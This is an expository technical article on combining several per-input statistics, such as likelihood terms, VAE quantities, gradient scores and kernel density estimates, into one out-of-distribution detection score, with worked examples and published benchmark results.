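# Combining several per-input statistics into one out-of-distribution score

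## Why is one number per input not enough to recognise unfamiliar data?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means deciding whether an input resembles the data a machine learning model was trained on. Training examples and new examples from the same source are in-distribution, meaning that they are all draws from one probability distribution. An OOD input is a draw from a different distribution. It may differ in content, like a selfie uploaded to a food classifier, or only in form, like a food photograph with the wrong colours. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) calls the first case semantic shift and the second covariate shift. It also shows that several research fields that developed separately, including anomaly detection and novelty detection, study closely related problems.

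Recognising unfamiliar data matters because models rarely fail visibly. In *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, Bomatter and Gouk (2026) trained a classifier to tell normal from abnormal electroencephalograms (EEGs, recordings of the brain's electrical activity), and it was right on 80.5% of ordinary test segments. When they added copies of the same segments sampled at 200 measurements a second instead of the 100 the classifier expected, accuracy over the mixture fell to 67.5%. An OOD detector that withheld suspicious segments brought accuracy back to 80.7%, but it also wrongly withheld 1.5% of the ordinary ones.

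The simplest detector computes one number from each input, called a per-input statistic, and compares it with a threshold. It can raise a false alarm by flagging an in-distribution input, or miss an out-of-distribution (OOD) input by letting it through. Moving the threshold to reduce one kind of error generally increases the other. Since nobody knows in advance what the OOD inputs will look like, the designer usually has to set the threshold using only held-out in-distribution examples, which played no part in training the model or fitting the detector. The designer chooses a tolerable false-alarm rate, say 1%, and sets the threshold so that the detector flags that share of the held-out examples.

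Researchers use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to compare detectors without choosing a threshold. It equals the probability that a random OOD input gets a more unusual score than a random in-distribution input. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. A value near 0 means that the detector almost always scores in-distribution inputs as more unusual than OOD inputs, which can happen in practice.

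### Thresholding the likelihood

The likelihood is the natural statistic to try first. A generative model learns a probability density p(x) that is high where training examples are dense and low where they are sparse, and log p(x) is the log-likelihood of the input x. *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (Bishop, 1994) proposed flagging inputs only when their density is low, to catch those on which a neural network's outputs would be unreliable. This one-sided rule worked for monitoring oil flow in pipelines, where each input had only 16 numbers.

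A generative model can assign higher likelihood to unfamiliar images than to images like those it was trained on. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, a deep generative model, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. They then measured the likelihood of unseen CIFAR-10 photographs and of images from SVHN, a collection of house numbers from Google Street View. They used bits per dimension, the negative base-2 log-likelihood divided by the number of pixel values, so lower means more likely. The CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.464 and the house numbers 2.389. Each image has 3,072 pixel values, so the log-likelihood of the house numbers was higher by an average of roughly 2,300 nats (the unit of a natural logarithm) per image. The same reversal appeared with two other kinds of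 generative model, and averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glow models left it almost unchanged. Images of a single flat colour had the highest likelihood of all.

Likelihood alone can perform worse than chance at detecting unfamiliar data. In *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Morningstar, Ham and colleagues (2020) trained on CIFAR-10 photographs and tested whether low likelihood could identify SVHN house numbers. The AUROC was 0.064, meaning that the photograph had the lower likelihood in about 94 of 100 random pairs. Flagging high likelihoods instead would work in this case but fail when the datasets are swapped. When they trained on SVHN and tested on CIFAR-10, the ordinary rule scored 0.990, so the flipped rule would have scored 0.010.

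The reversal also occurs in newer models. Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, repeated the CIFAR-10 against SVHN test with a modern continuous flow model and got an AUROC of 0.105. In the EEG benchmark, the likelihood worked well for one change and reversed for another within the same dataset. Its AUROC was up to 0.950 when the reference electrode was changed, but 0.016 when everything above 15 Hz was filtered out, which makes the signal smoother. The reversal is uncommon in tabular data, however, as the title of *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) indicates.

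Why would smooth or simple inputs get high likelihoods? Nalisnick and colleagues put it in terms of variance. SVHN and CIFAR-10 have nearly the same average image, but SVHN varies less around it, so it "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. To a second-order approximation, with equal means, the difference in average log-likelihood between foreign data q and training data p is

½ Tr[ H (Σ_q − Σ_p) ],

where Σ_q and Σ_p are the two covariance matrices and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the model's log density. For a simplified version of Glow they showed that the relevant curvature is negative whatever values training gives the parameters. Data with smaller variance therefore come out ahead. They call the approximation crude, but it made a prediction that they could check: pushing images towards grey, which shrinks their variance, did raise their likelihood.

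Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, start from a more general identity, due to Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem. Write P for the training distribution, Q for the foreign one and p_θ for the model. The average log-likelihood of normal inputs minus that of foreign inputs is

KL(Q‖p_θ) − KL(P‖p_θ) + H(Q) − H(P).

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a non-negative measure of the mismatch between two distributions, and H is now the entropy, the average of the negative log density. A perfect model makes the second term zero, but the expression is still negative if the entropy of the training data exceeds that of the foreign data by enough, so a better fit alone may not help. Kim and Yoon tested the role of entropy by adding faint random noise to the SVHN images. Once the noise had a standard deviation above about 0.01, the likelihood's AUROC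 climbed rapidly towards 1. The images still showed house numbers and were only less smooth, which suggests that the likelihood depends little on what an image shows.

### High density is not typicality

A standard Gaussian distribution in 100 dimensions shows the same trouble with no neural network involved. Each input is a list of 100 independent numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and its negative log-likelihood is

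−log p(x) = ‖x‖²/2 + 50 log 2π,

where ‖x‖ is the distance from the origin. The density is highest at the origin, where the negative log-likelihood is 91.9 nats. Yet draws from this distribution are practically never near the origin. The squared distance is a sum of 100 terms that average 1 each, so it averages 100, and the distance itself stays close to 10 with a spread of about 0.7. The chance of a draw within distance 5 is below one in ten trillion.

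In a 100-dimensional standard Gaussian, the density falls with distance r from the origin, but the amount of space at that distance grows as the 99th power of r. The product of the two peaks near r = 10, so most draws land in a thin shell around that radius. Their negative log-likelihood averages 141.9 nats, with a standard deviation of about 7.1. The origin's is 50 nats lower, about 7 standard deviations below the average. A rule that flags only low density would therefore pass the origin as the most normal input possible, even though its likelihood is far outside the range of almost all real draws.

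Suppose the foreign data has the same mean but half the spread, so that each coordinate has standard deviation 0.5. These inputs lie near radius 5 and have an average negative log-likelihood of 104.4 nats, so the model rates them as much likelier than genuine draws. Similarly, SVHN images have less spread than CIFAR-10 images around a similar mean, and models trained on CIFAR-10 can assign them higher likelihoods.

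Draws from a distribution tend to land in what information theory calls its typical set, the inputs whose negative log-likelihood is within a small margin of the entropy. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) turned this definition into a test in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*. They estimated the entropy as the average negative log-likelihood of the training data, and flagged inputs whose own value was too far from it in either direction. The test was designed for batches, where averaging makes the signal clearer. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, it flagged 42% of two-image SVHN batches and all ten-image ones, while flagging 1% of CIFAR-10 batches. Morningstar and colleagues applied it to single images and found an AUROC of 0.870, compared with 0.064 for the plain likelihood.

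Researchers still dispute whether typicality causes the reversal. Bomatter and colleagues note that Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath attributed it instead to errors in the models' density estimates. The dispute matters less for building a detector, because a two-sided test catches abnormally high likelihoods whatever their cause.

Whether an input looks unusual depends on what is measured, so a test based on likelihood alone catches only inputs whose likelihood is unusual. In the Gaussian example, an input whose first coordinate is 10 and whose other 99 are all 0 lies exactly 10 from the origin. Its negative log-likelihood is therefore 141.9 nats, which equals the average, and it passes both the one-sided rule and the typicality test. Yet no one will ever see a coordinate 10 standard deviations out in a genuine draw, and recording the largest coordinate, which is about 2.5 in an ordinary draw,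 would expose the input. Morningstar and colleagues make a similar point with the origin, whose first coordinate of 0 is ordinary but whose largest coordinate, also 0, is extremely atypical.

### When the likelihood is ordinary and the input is not

Nalisnick and colleagues reported such a case in their 2019 typicality paper, using a real model, Glow, trained on CelebA, a collection of photographs of celebrities' faces, and tested on CIFAR-10. The log-likelihoods of the two collections peaked at nearly the same value. The CIFAR-10 images, taken together, lay even closer to the estimated entropy than unseen faces did, so no threshold in the paper's test could reject them and keep the faces. Nalisnick and colleagues considered this a fundamental limitation of deep generative models' likelihoods.

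Morningstar and colleagues disagreed, and their argument depends on how Glow computes a likelihood. Glow is a flow model, an invertible network that turns each input x into a latent vector z of the same size. Training pushes the latent vectors towards a simple distribution, usually a standard Gaussian. The log-likelihood is then a sum of two parts:

log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det J(x)|.

The first part, the latent term, is the log density of z under the Gaussian. The second is the Jacobian term, where J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of z with respect to x, and its determinant measures how much the network stretches or squeezes volume around x. Computing the density correctly requires both terms, but on an unfamiliar input they need not depart from their usual values in the same direction.

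Suppose that on normal data the two terms are independent and, after rescaling, each follows a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An input with a latent term of +4 and a Jacobian term of −4 has a sum of 0, exactly the average, so the sum gives no sign that the input is unusual. Yet only about one in 16,000 normal inputs would have a latent term at least that far from 0, and the same is true of the Jacobian term.

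Morningstar and colleagues' plot of the latent term against the Jacobian term for the CelebA model shows why one number is not enough. Inputs of equal likelihood lie on diagonal lines with slope −1. A likelihood threshold accepts everything on one side of one such line, while the typicality test accepts the strip between two of them. The faces form a cloud inside the strip, and the CIFAR-10 images form another cloud elsewhere along the same strip. Both rules therefore accept most of the CIFAR-10 images, with an AUROC of 0.404 for likelihood and 0.634 for typicality. A rule that uses the two coordinates separately can draw a boundary around the faces, which raised the AUROC to 0.861.

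The picture is persuasive for that model, but less so as a general law. In 2026, Bomatter and colleagues tested the same pair of datasets with their continuous flow. The plain likelihood scored 0.728, typicality 0.688, and the method that also uses the separate terms 0.717, so summing the terms had lost little useful information. The split also doesn't explain the original reversal. In the CIFAR-10 model, the Jacobian term accounted for most of the increase in SVHN's likelihood, but when Nalisnick and colleagues rebuilt Glow so that this term was the same for every input, SVHN still had the higher likelihood.

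The typicality test can also fail without any cancellation. If a training set is varied, its likelihoods spread widely, and those of a more uniform unfamiliar set can fall in the middle of that range. With the 2026 model trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on CelebA, typicality scored 0.421, below chance, meaning that it tended to rate the faces as more typical of CIFAR-10 than CIFAR-10's own photographs.

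Researchers have tried other fixes, such as dividing by the likelihood under a second model or correcting for how well an image compresses. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) points out that most of these methods still base the decision on one or a few numbers derived from the likelihood. If an unfamiliar input gets a value that is common among familiar inputs, a single number can't flag it, however odd the input is in other respects. An unfamiliar input is less likely to get common values on several statistics at once, provided that the statistics respond to different properties of the input.

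### Density of states

The best-known method that does this is DoSE, the density of states estimator of Morningstar and colleagues. The name comes from statistical physics, where the probability of finding a system at a given energy depends on how probable each state with that energy is and how many such states there are. The density of states is the second quantity, the number of states that share a given value of some property, such as energy.

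In the Gaussian example the negative log-likelihood u plays the part of energy, and its distribution is proportional to

e^(−u) · (u − 91.9)^49.

The first factor is the probability density of a single point, which is higher when u is low. The second is a measure of how many points have a given u, and it is zero at the origin, where u is 91.9. A detector that uses only the likelihood leaves out the second factor.

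Nobody can calculate from first principles how many images share a given value of a statistic, but one can compute the statistic on many normal inputs and see which values occur. Morningstar and colleagues describe the result as the "probability of the model probability", meaning how often normal inputs receive a value like this one, rather than how probable the model makes this input. This frequency is the product of the number of possible inputs with that value and the probability of each, so the physical term "density of states", which covers only the number, is a loose fit. The same procedure works for any statistic, even one that can't be interpreted as a probability and for which we don't know whether high or low values indicate unfamiliar data.

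The general recipe has four steps.

1. Train a model on normal data, keeping some examples aside as a held-out set, and choose k statistics to compute from it. Each input x then becomes a short list of numbers, T₁(x), …, T_k(x). For Glow, DoSE uses three: the log-likelihood and its two terms.
2. Compute the list for many normal inputs and fit something that describes where the lists fall. It may be a separate density for each statistic, or a joint model of the whole list, such as a one-class classifier, which learns a region containing most of the normal examples.
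3. For a new input, compute the same statistics and reduce them to a combined score S(x), which is low when the values are rare among normal data.
4. Decide what share of held-out inputs one can afford to flag, find the score τ below which that share falls, and flag any new input with S(x) < τ.

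## Which statistics are computed, and how are they chosen without examples of outliers?

Any number computed from a single input could serve as a statistic, so there are far more candidates than a detector could use. In practice, most come from an already trained model. They may be parts of a generative model's likelihood, gradients of that likelihood, a denoiser's errors, or values inside a classifier. These statistics are usually straightforward to compute, but choosing among them is harder because the designer has no outliers to test them on.

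### Five statistics from a variational autoencoder

A variational autoencoder (VAE) learns to compress inputs and reconstruct them. Its encoder turns an input x into a probability distribution q(z|x), called the posterior, over short codes z. Its decoder turns a code into a distribution p(x|z) over inputs. A third distribution, the prior r(z), describes which codes are common overall. In Morningstar and colleagues' experiments, each code was only two numbers. DoSE computes five statistics from the VAE. Below, E means the average over codes drawn from q(z|x).

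- **Cross-entropy**, −E[log r(z)], is high when the encoder places the input among codes that are rare overall.
- **Posterior entropy**, −E[log q(z|x)], is high when the encoder is unsure which code fits the input.
- **Rate**, E[log q(z|x) − log r(z)], is the KL divergence from the posterior to the prior. It measures how much the encoder's description of this input differs from its description of inputs in general.
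- **Distortion**, E[log p(x|z)], measures how well the decoder reproduces the input from its code. The name usually refers to the negative of this quantity, but the sign makes no difference when the score depends only on how common a value is.
- **Importance-weighted likelihood**, log (1/16) Σ p(x|zᵢ) r(zᵢ)/q(zᵢ|x), estimates log p(x) from 16 codes drawn from the posterior. Dividing by q(zᵢ|x) corrects for the fact that the encoder proposes codes that suit the input.

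Morningstar and colleagues also used 16 random codes to estimate the other averages. They derived the random seed from the input, so the same input always gets the same values.

The rate is the cross-entropy minus the posterior entropy, so it adds no information to those two. But inputs with the same rate can differ in both of the other statistics. Suppose that a code is a single number, the prior is a standard Gaussian, and the posterior is a Gaussian with mean m and standard deviation s. One input has m = 0 and s = 0.05, so the encoder places it at the centre of the code space with high confidence. Another has m = 2 and s = 0.4, so the encoder places it well off centre with less confidence. Both have a rate of 2.50 nats, but their cross-entropies are 0.92 and 3.00 nats, and their entropies are −1.58 and 0.50 nats.

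Which of the five statistics is useful depends on the data. When Morningstar and colleagues trained a VAE on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the likelihood separated unfamiliar datasets from MNIST well. When they trained on FashionMNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing, the likelihoods of normal and unfamiliar images often overlapped strongly, and the rate was much more informative.

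### Three statistics from Glow

For Glow, DoSE uses the log-likelihood and the two terms that add up to it, the latent term log p(z) and the Jacobian term log |det J(x)|. Any two of these determine the third, so the three statistics contain only as much information as two. The five VAE statistics contain at most as much as four.

The log-likelihood is redundant because it is the sum of the latent and Jacobian terms, but it can still help a method that treats each statistic separately. Suppose that on normal data the two terms each have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is −0.9. Their sum then has a standard deviation of only about 0.45. An input that is 1 above average on both terms is ordinary on each, but its log-likelihood is 2 above average, or about 4.5 standard deviations. A joint model of the two terms could detect this input without the sum.

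### Gradients, denoisers and classifiers

Some generative models have neither a code nor a Jacobian term. PixelCNN++, for example, predicts an image one pixel at a time. Bergamin, Mattei and colleagues (2022), in *Model-agnostic out-of-distribution detection using combined statistical tests*, looked for statistics that work with any differentiable generative model. They used the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the model's parameters, which shows how the parameters would have to change to make the input more likely. From it they computed Rao's score statistic, a classical test from 1948:

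S(x) = ∇ℓ(x)ᵀ I⁻¹ ∇ℓ(x), with ℓ(x) = log p(x).

Here I is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how large the gradient's components usually are and how they vary together. For a deep network it is too big to store or invert, so Bergamin and colleagues kept only its diagonal. In effect, they squared each component of the gradient, divided it by that component's average square on the training data, and summed the results.

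Without that division, the statistic is essentially the length of the gradient, which can fail badly. With a hierarchical VAE trained on SVHN and tested on CIFAR-10, the gradient's length had an AUROC of 0.101, compared with 0.986 for the score statistic. Both statistics take a lot of computation because they require a separate gradient for every input.

Denoisers can supply a whole series of statistics. Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, used a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from data. They add noise of strength σ to an input to get x_σ, let the model produce a cleaned version D_σ(x_σ), and compare the two:

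φ_{σ,m}(x) = d_m(x_σ, D_σ(x_σ)).

Each d_m is a different measure of discrepancy, so M measures at N noise levels give N × M statistics. For images the measures include squared pixel error, similarity of local structure, distance in the feature space of another network, and differences in texture and spatial frequency. Jaziri and colleagues include the texture and frequency measures because the feature-space distance misses changes that don't affect the network's features. For tabular data they use squared error and a check on whether the model preserved the ordering of the feature values.

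Classifiers offer statistics at each layer. A common one is the Mahalanobis distance,

min_k (h − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_k),

where h is the layer's output for the input, μ_k is the average output for class k, and Σ is the covariance matrix within classes. It measures how far the input lies from the nearest class, relative to the normal spread in that direction. Where one measures can matter a great deal. Jaziri and colleagues note that an adversarial image, altered slightly to fool a classifier, looks almost normal as pixels but can produce very different values deeper in the network. A few black pixels can have the opposite effect: they are obvious in the image but barely change the deeper layers.

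An existing detector also outputs one number per input, so its output can serve as a statistic. *Expecting The Unexpected* (Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues, 2023) builds its combined score entirely from such outputs. One is the maximum softmax probability, the probability that a classifier gives to its top class.

### A bound that does not choose

Morningstar and colleagues tried to derive a criterion for a good statistic from the idea of the typical set. Let p be the true distribution of normal inputs and q the density used for scoring. A normal input X misses the typical set if −log q(X) differs from the entropy H(p) by more than a margin ε. Call the difference Y:

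Y = −log q(X) − H(p).

Markov's inequality states that a non-negative random quantity exceeds a level t with probability at most its average divided by t. Applying it to Y² with t = ε² gives

P(|Y| > ε) ≤ E[Y²] / ε².

The average of a square is the square of the average plus the variance. The average of −log q(X) exceeds H(p) by exactly KL(p‖q), so that is the average of Y. Subtracting the constant H(p) doesn't change the variance. Hence

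P(|Y| > ε) ≤ ( KL(p‖q)² + Var[log q(X)] ) / ε².

Averaging over a batch of s inputs divides the variance by s, but the variance is not reduced for a single input. Ordinary maximum-likelihood training minimises only the KL divergence, not this variance. Morningstar and colleagues therefore conclude that a model can fit its data well and still give a poor score for single inputs.

The bound is correct but loose. For the 100-dimensional Gaussian with a perfect model, the KL divergence is 0 and the variance is 50. With a margin of 20 nats, the bound allows up to 12.5% of normal inputs to fall outside the typical set, but the true share is about 0.6%.

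Using it to compare statistics is much more problematic because the entropy of real images is unknown. Morningstar and colleagues suggest trying several values or substituting the model's own estimate. They also mention the range from 0 to the entropy of completely random pixels, but for a 32 × 32 colour image that range reaches about 17,000 nats.

The criterion also compares quantities defined over different things, because DoSE's q is a density over a few statistics and H(p) is the entropy of whole inputs. Three independent, standardised Gaussian statistics have an average negative log density of 4.3 nats, while Glow's estimate for a CIFAR-10 image is about 7,400 nats. Subtracting the second from the first gives a large negative number in place of the KL divergence, which can never be negative. A density that fits its statistics badly can even do better on the criterion, because its average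 negative log density is higher and therefore closer to 7,400. Morningstar and colleagues do warn that a mismatch in support, meaning the set of possible values, can produce an inconsistent sign.

Measuring both quantities over the statistics would remove the mismatch, but the bound would still describe only normal inputs. For example, suppose a statistic is a number drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, regardless of the input. Its log density is 0 everywhere in that range, so a perfect fit has zero KL divergence and zero variance. This gives the best possible bound, even though the statistic is useless for detecting outliers.

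When Morningstar and colleagues evaluated the criterion, several statistics got indistinguishable values, possibly in part because the large entropy term is much larger than any difference between them. They could not tell which statistic was the most informative, so they combined them. This makes sense only if the weaker statistics do little harm.

### Choosing with normal data alone

Guille-Escuret and colleagues used a more practical rule for BROAD, their benchmark of five kinds of unusual image: new classes, adversarial attacks, synthetic images, corruptions such as blur, and images containing several classes. They started with 17 detection scores for two ImageNet classifiers, a vision transformer and a ResNet-50, then made two checks on held-out normal images.

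1. Find groups of scores that are strongly correlated, and avoid keeping several from the same group.
2. Within a group, prefer the score that best predicts the classifier's own mistakes, as measured by the AUROC for separating misclassified images from correctly classified ones.

They also dropped two scores that predicted mistakes no better than chance. This left eight scores for each classifier, but the sets differed because the correlations differed between the networks. Another set, which took less compute, had five scores.

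The second check uses the classifier's mistakes as a substitute for outliers, so it needs labelled data but no OOD examples. This substitute is imperfect because an unfamiliar input need not resemble a familiar one that the classifier finds difficult. On the vision transformer, the Mahalanobis distance averaged over all layers predicted mistakes with an AUROC of only 0.55. Guille-Escuret and colleagues kept it anyway, and it was the best single detector of adversarial attacks (0.86) and corruptions (0.96). The maximum softmax probability was the best predictor of mistakes, at 0.89, but reached only 0.58 on attacks and 0.79 on corruptions. A strict cut-off on error prediction would have removed the better detector of both attacks and corruptions.

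Low correlation between two scores on normal data doesn't show how they behave on outliers, and it can be hard to achieve. *CORE* (2026) splits a classifier's features into two perpendicular parts and takes one score from each, so that the two should fail on different inputs. The scores still had a correlation of 0.30 to 0.40 on held-out data.

Another approach is to make artificial outliers from the training data. In *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) leave out some classes, retrain the classifier on the rest, and treat the omitted classes as outliers. They repeat this with different classes and choose the detector settings that work best on average. For detectors with many parameters, this worked better than tuning on random noise or adversarial images, and it worked about as well for those with few. They developed the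 procedure to tune detectors, but one could also use it to choose statistics.

However, using artificial outliers also requires assumptions. Mondal and colleagues found that even the ranking of established detectors could change with the dataset used for tuning. Missing classes are a reasonable substitute for new kinds of object, but there is less reason to expect them to represent blur or a faulty sensor.

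Fully automatic selection has a poor record. *From Zero to Hero* (2026) cites a 2023 meta-analysis of measures that rank outlier detectors without labelled outliers, which found that detectors selected this way were not significantly better than ones picked at random. Weights are also hard to choose. *Don't Replace, Complement* (2026) adds a second signal to an existing detector with a fixed weight of 0.5, but the best weight depended on the network, and a larger weight could improve detection of subtle outliers but worsen detection of obvious ones.

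Jaziri and colleagues aim for a "partially orthogonal set" of measures, meaning that each should respond to something the others miss, but they don't claim that their set is optimal. They recommend choosing measures according to the shifts that matter in the application. This choice relies on prior knowledge about likely outliers, even though the detector uses no examples of them.

### Do the statistics fail on different outliers?

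Bergamin and colleagues chose their pair, typicality and the score statistic, with a theoretical argument. Suppose that normal inputs follow a standard Gaussian in D dimensions, and that the model has learned this distribution correctly but treats its mean as an adjustable parameter. For a batch of n inputs, the two statistics are

score = ‖x₁ + … + x_n‖² and typicality = | (‖x₁‖² + … + ‖x_n‖²)/(2n) − D/2 |.

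In both cases a high value counts as unusual. Typicality fails, for example, if we take two normal draws and remove every minus sign. This doesn't change the length of either input, so the typicality stays the same. But the coordinates are now all positive, so they no longer cancel when the inputs are added together. In 100 dimensions, the score statistic averages 327 for such a pair and 200 for a normal pair, a difference of about 4.5 standard deviations.

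The score statistic fails on a single input at the origin, where it is 0, the least suspicious value possible. But typicality is 50 there, far above its normal range.

The argument is less convincing for detectors that judge one input at a time. With n = 1, the score is ‖x‖² and the typicality is |‖x‖² − D|/2, so both depend only on the input's norm. Removing the minus signs from a single input changes neither. The score test misses the origin only because it ignores unusually low values, and a two-sided test would catch it. In this Gaussian model, typicality adds nothing to a two-sided score test of a single input.

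Deep models have many more parameters, and their gradients need not be so closely tied to the likelihood. Bergamin and colleagues measured a correlation of −0.014 between the two statistics for a PixelCNN++ trained on FashionMNIST. That correlation alone is weak evidence of independence, because in the Gaussian model with 784 dimensions, the number of pixels in a FashionMNIST image, the correlation for single inputs is only about 0.04 even though the score completely determines the typicality. Better evidence is that when they combined the two tests' p-values, the result followed the distribution expected for independent tests.

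Their experiments also show that the better statistic changes with the data. All these figures are for single images.

| Model | Training data → test data | Typicality AUROC | Score statistic AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glow | FashionMNIST → MNIST | 0.481 | 0.911 |
| Hierarchical VAE | FashionMNIST → MNIST | 0.488 | 0.958 |
| Glow | CIFAR-10 → SVHN | 0.865 | 0.794 |
| Hierarchical VAE | CIFAR-10 → SVHN | 0.868 | 0.734 |

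How well a statistic detects outliers can differ even between two checkpoints of the same model. Bergamin and colleagues compared two checkpoints of the CIFAR-10 Glow that had the same test likelihood. On SVHN, the score statistic's AUROC was 0.794 for one and 0.689 for the other. A designer comparing the checkpoints by likelihood could not have predicted this difference.

*Representation Trajectories Matters* (2026) tests more directly what an added statistic contributes, using a controlled comparison. It starts from an improved Mahalanobis distance and adds one other score at a time, always with the same weight, across 24 combinations of network and benchmark. Performance is measured by FPR95, the error rate on one class of inputs when the threshold gets 95% of the other class right. Adding a score for how unusual an input's path through the network's layers is lowered FPR95 by 3.4 percentage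 points on average and helped in 22 cases. Adding random noise helped in none, so the gain did not come from the combination rule itself. Adding another variant of the Mahalanobis distance lowered FPR95 by 3.1 points and also helped in 22 cases, so a useful second statistic need not be of a different kind from the first. The comparison required real OOD data, so a designer without any could not have used it to choose the second statistic.

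## How does adding up separate log densities produce a score?

The simplest way to turn an input's statistics into one score is to estimate how common each value is among normal inputs, take the logarithm of each estimate, and add up the results. DoSE does this in its basic form, and some anomaly detectors for tabular data did so years earlier.

### DoSE as an algorithm

The procedure of Morningstar and colleagues has six steps.

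1. Hold out a random part of the training set, 10% in their experiments, and train a generative model on the rest.
2. Compute the chosen statistics for every training example.
3. Fit a separate one-dimensional density to the training values of each statistic. (Another version fits a one-class classifier to all the statistics together.)
4. For every training and held-out example, look up the log density of each statistic and add them.
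5. Check that training and held-out examples get similar scores, since a model that has memorised its training examples may give them unrepresentative statistics.
6. Decide how many of the lowest-scoring held-out examples to discard, such as 60 out of 6,000 for a false-alarm rate of 1%, and use the score that separates them from the rest as the threshold.

The density in step 3 is a kernel density estimate (KDE). It places a small bump on every training value and averages the bumps, so it is high where many training values lie close together. If statistic j has the training values t₁ⱼ, …, tₙⱼ, its estimated density at a value t is

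fⱼ(t) = (1 / (n hⱼ)) Σᵢ φ( (t − tᵢⱼ) / hⱼ ), with φ(u) = e^(−u²/2) / √(2π).

Here φ is the standard Gaussian density, called the kernel, and the bandwidth hⱼ sets the width of the bumps. The combined score is

S(x) = log f₁(T₁(x)) + … + log f_k(T_k(x)).

Adding the log densities gives the logarithm of their product. Morningstar and colleagues give the product form in their main text and call it a product of experts. If one density is close to zero, the product is too, even when the others are ordinary.

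### A worked example

Suppose five training inputs have the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on statistic A and 11, 12, 13, 14 and 15 on statistic B, and both bandwidths are 1. A new input has the value 3 on A and 14 on B. On A, it is 2, 1, 0, 1 and 2 units from the training values, and at those distances the bumps have heights of 0.054, 0.242, 0.399, 0.242 and 0.054. Their average is a density of 0.198, which has a logarithm of −1.62. The same calculation on B gives a density of 0.188 and a logarithm of −1.67, so the two logarithms add up to a combined score of −3.29.

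Another input also has the value 3 on A, but its value on B is 20, which is 5 above the largest training value. The nearest bump has a height of 0.0000015 there, and the other four add almost nothing. Averaging the five heights gives a log density of −15.02 for B, which lowers the score to −16.64. Because the score is a sum, it is easy to see that B caused the drop.

The appendix to Morningstar and colleagues' paper instead defines the score as a sum of the densities, without logarithms, although step 4 of the procedure specifies the "sum of the log-probabilities". The missing logarithm is probably a slip, because an experiment later in the same appendix adds log-likelihoods to the scores. But anyone who implemented the printed formula would get a different detector. A third input, just below the training range on both statistics, shows the difference.

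| Value on A | Value on B | Density on A | Density on B | Sum of densities | Sum of log densities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14 | 0.198 | 0.188 | 0.386 | −3.29 |
| 0 | 10 | 0.060 | 0.060 | 0.120 | −5.62 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.198 | 0.0000003 | 0.198 | −16.64 |

The sum of densities ranks the input with the extremely unusual B value as more normal than the one that is slightly unusual on both statistics. The sum can't fall below 0.198 when A is 3, whatever the value of B.

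A sum of densities also depends on the units. Multiplying a statistic's values and bandwidth by 100 divides its densities by 100, so the statistic contributes almost nothing to the sum. In a sum of log densities, the same change subtracts about 4.6 from every input's score, which doesn't change the ranking.

### Bandwidth and tails

Choosing the bandwidth is the main decision in fitting a KDE. Morningstar and colleagues used the default in SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing. The documentation of SciPy's *gaussian_kde* warns that the bandwidth affects the estimate much more than the shape of the kernel does. By default it applies Scott's rule, which multiplies the standard deviation of the data by

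n^(−1/(d+4)),

where n is the number of training values and d is the number of dimensions. For the five values in the worked example, the rule gives a bandwidth of 1.15. For 60,000 values of one statistic, it gives 0.111 standard deviations.

Changing the bandwidth has little effect on the log density in the middle of the data but a very large effect outside it. These are the log densities of two values of statistic B from the worked example.

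| Bandwidth | Log density at 14 | Log density at 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.60 | −51.8 |
| 1 | −1.67 | −15.0 |
| 2 | −1.91 | −6.1 |

Beyond the outermost training value, the nearest bump soon supplies nearly all of the density. At a distance D from that value, the bump's log density is about (D/h)²/2 nats below its peak. With 60,000 values, Scott's rule sets h to about 0.111 standard deviations, so the log density falls by about 1,000 nats at 5 standard deviations beyond the outermost value. If the statistic really followed a Gaussian distribution, the outermost of 60,000 values would typically lie a little over 4 standard deviations from the mean, and the true log density would fall by only about 34 nats over the same distance. The other 970 or so nats come from the narrowness of the bumps. There are no training values that far out to show how quickly the density should fall.

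One extreme statistic can therefore dominate the sum. The other statistics can't offset it, because there is a limit to how typical a value can be. For a Gaussian statistic, the most typical value has a log density only half a nat above the average, so four statistics at their most typical values add only 2 nats in total, compared with the extreme statistic's loss of 1,000.

This is usually what a designer wants, since one very abnormal value is a good reason to flag an input. With five independent Gaussian statistics and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the threshold lies about 7.5 nats below the highest possible score. A loss of 34 nats would cross it, so the exaggerated tail makes no difference to a yes-or-no decision on this input. The tail matters more near the edge of the training range. A value one standard deviation beyond the outermost training value lowers the score by 41 nats, more than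 small deviations on the other statistics could plausibly add up to.

The steep tails also cause trouble when the training values are unrepresentative. If the model has memorised its training examples, even normal new inputs can fall outside the training range on some statistics, which can lower their score by many nats. The training examples' own scores would not show this problem, because each training value lies under the peak of its own bump. With 60,000 values and a bandwidth of 0.111 standard deviations, that bump alone keeps the log density above −9.8 when the statistic is measured in standard deviations. A held-out value has no such bump and can score far lower, so the threshold has to be set using held-out examples.

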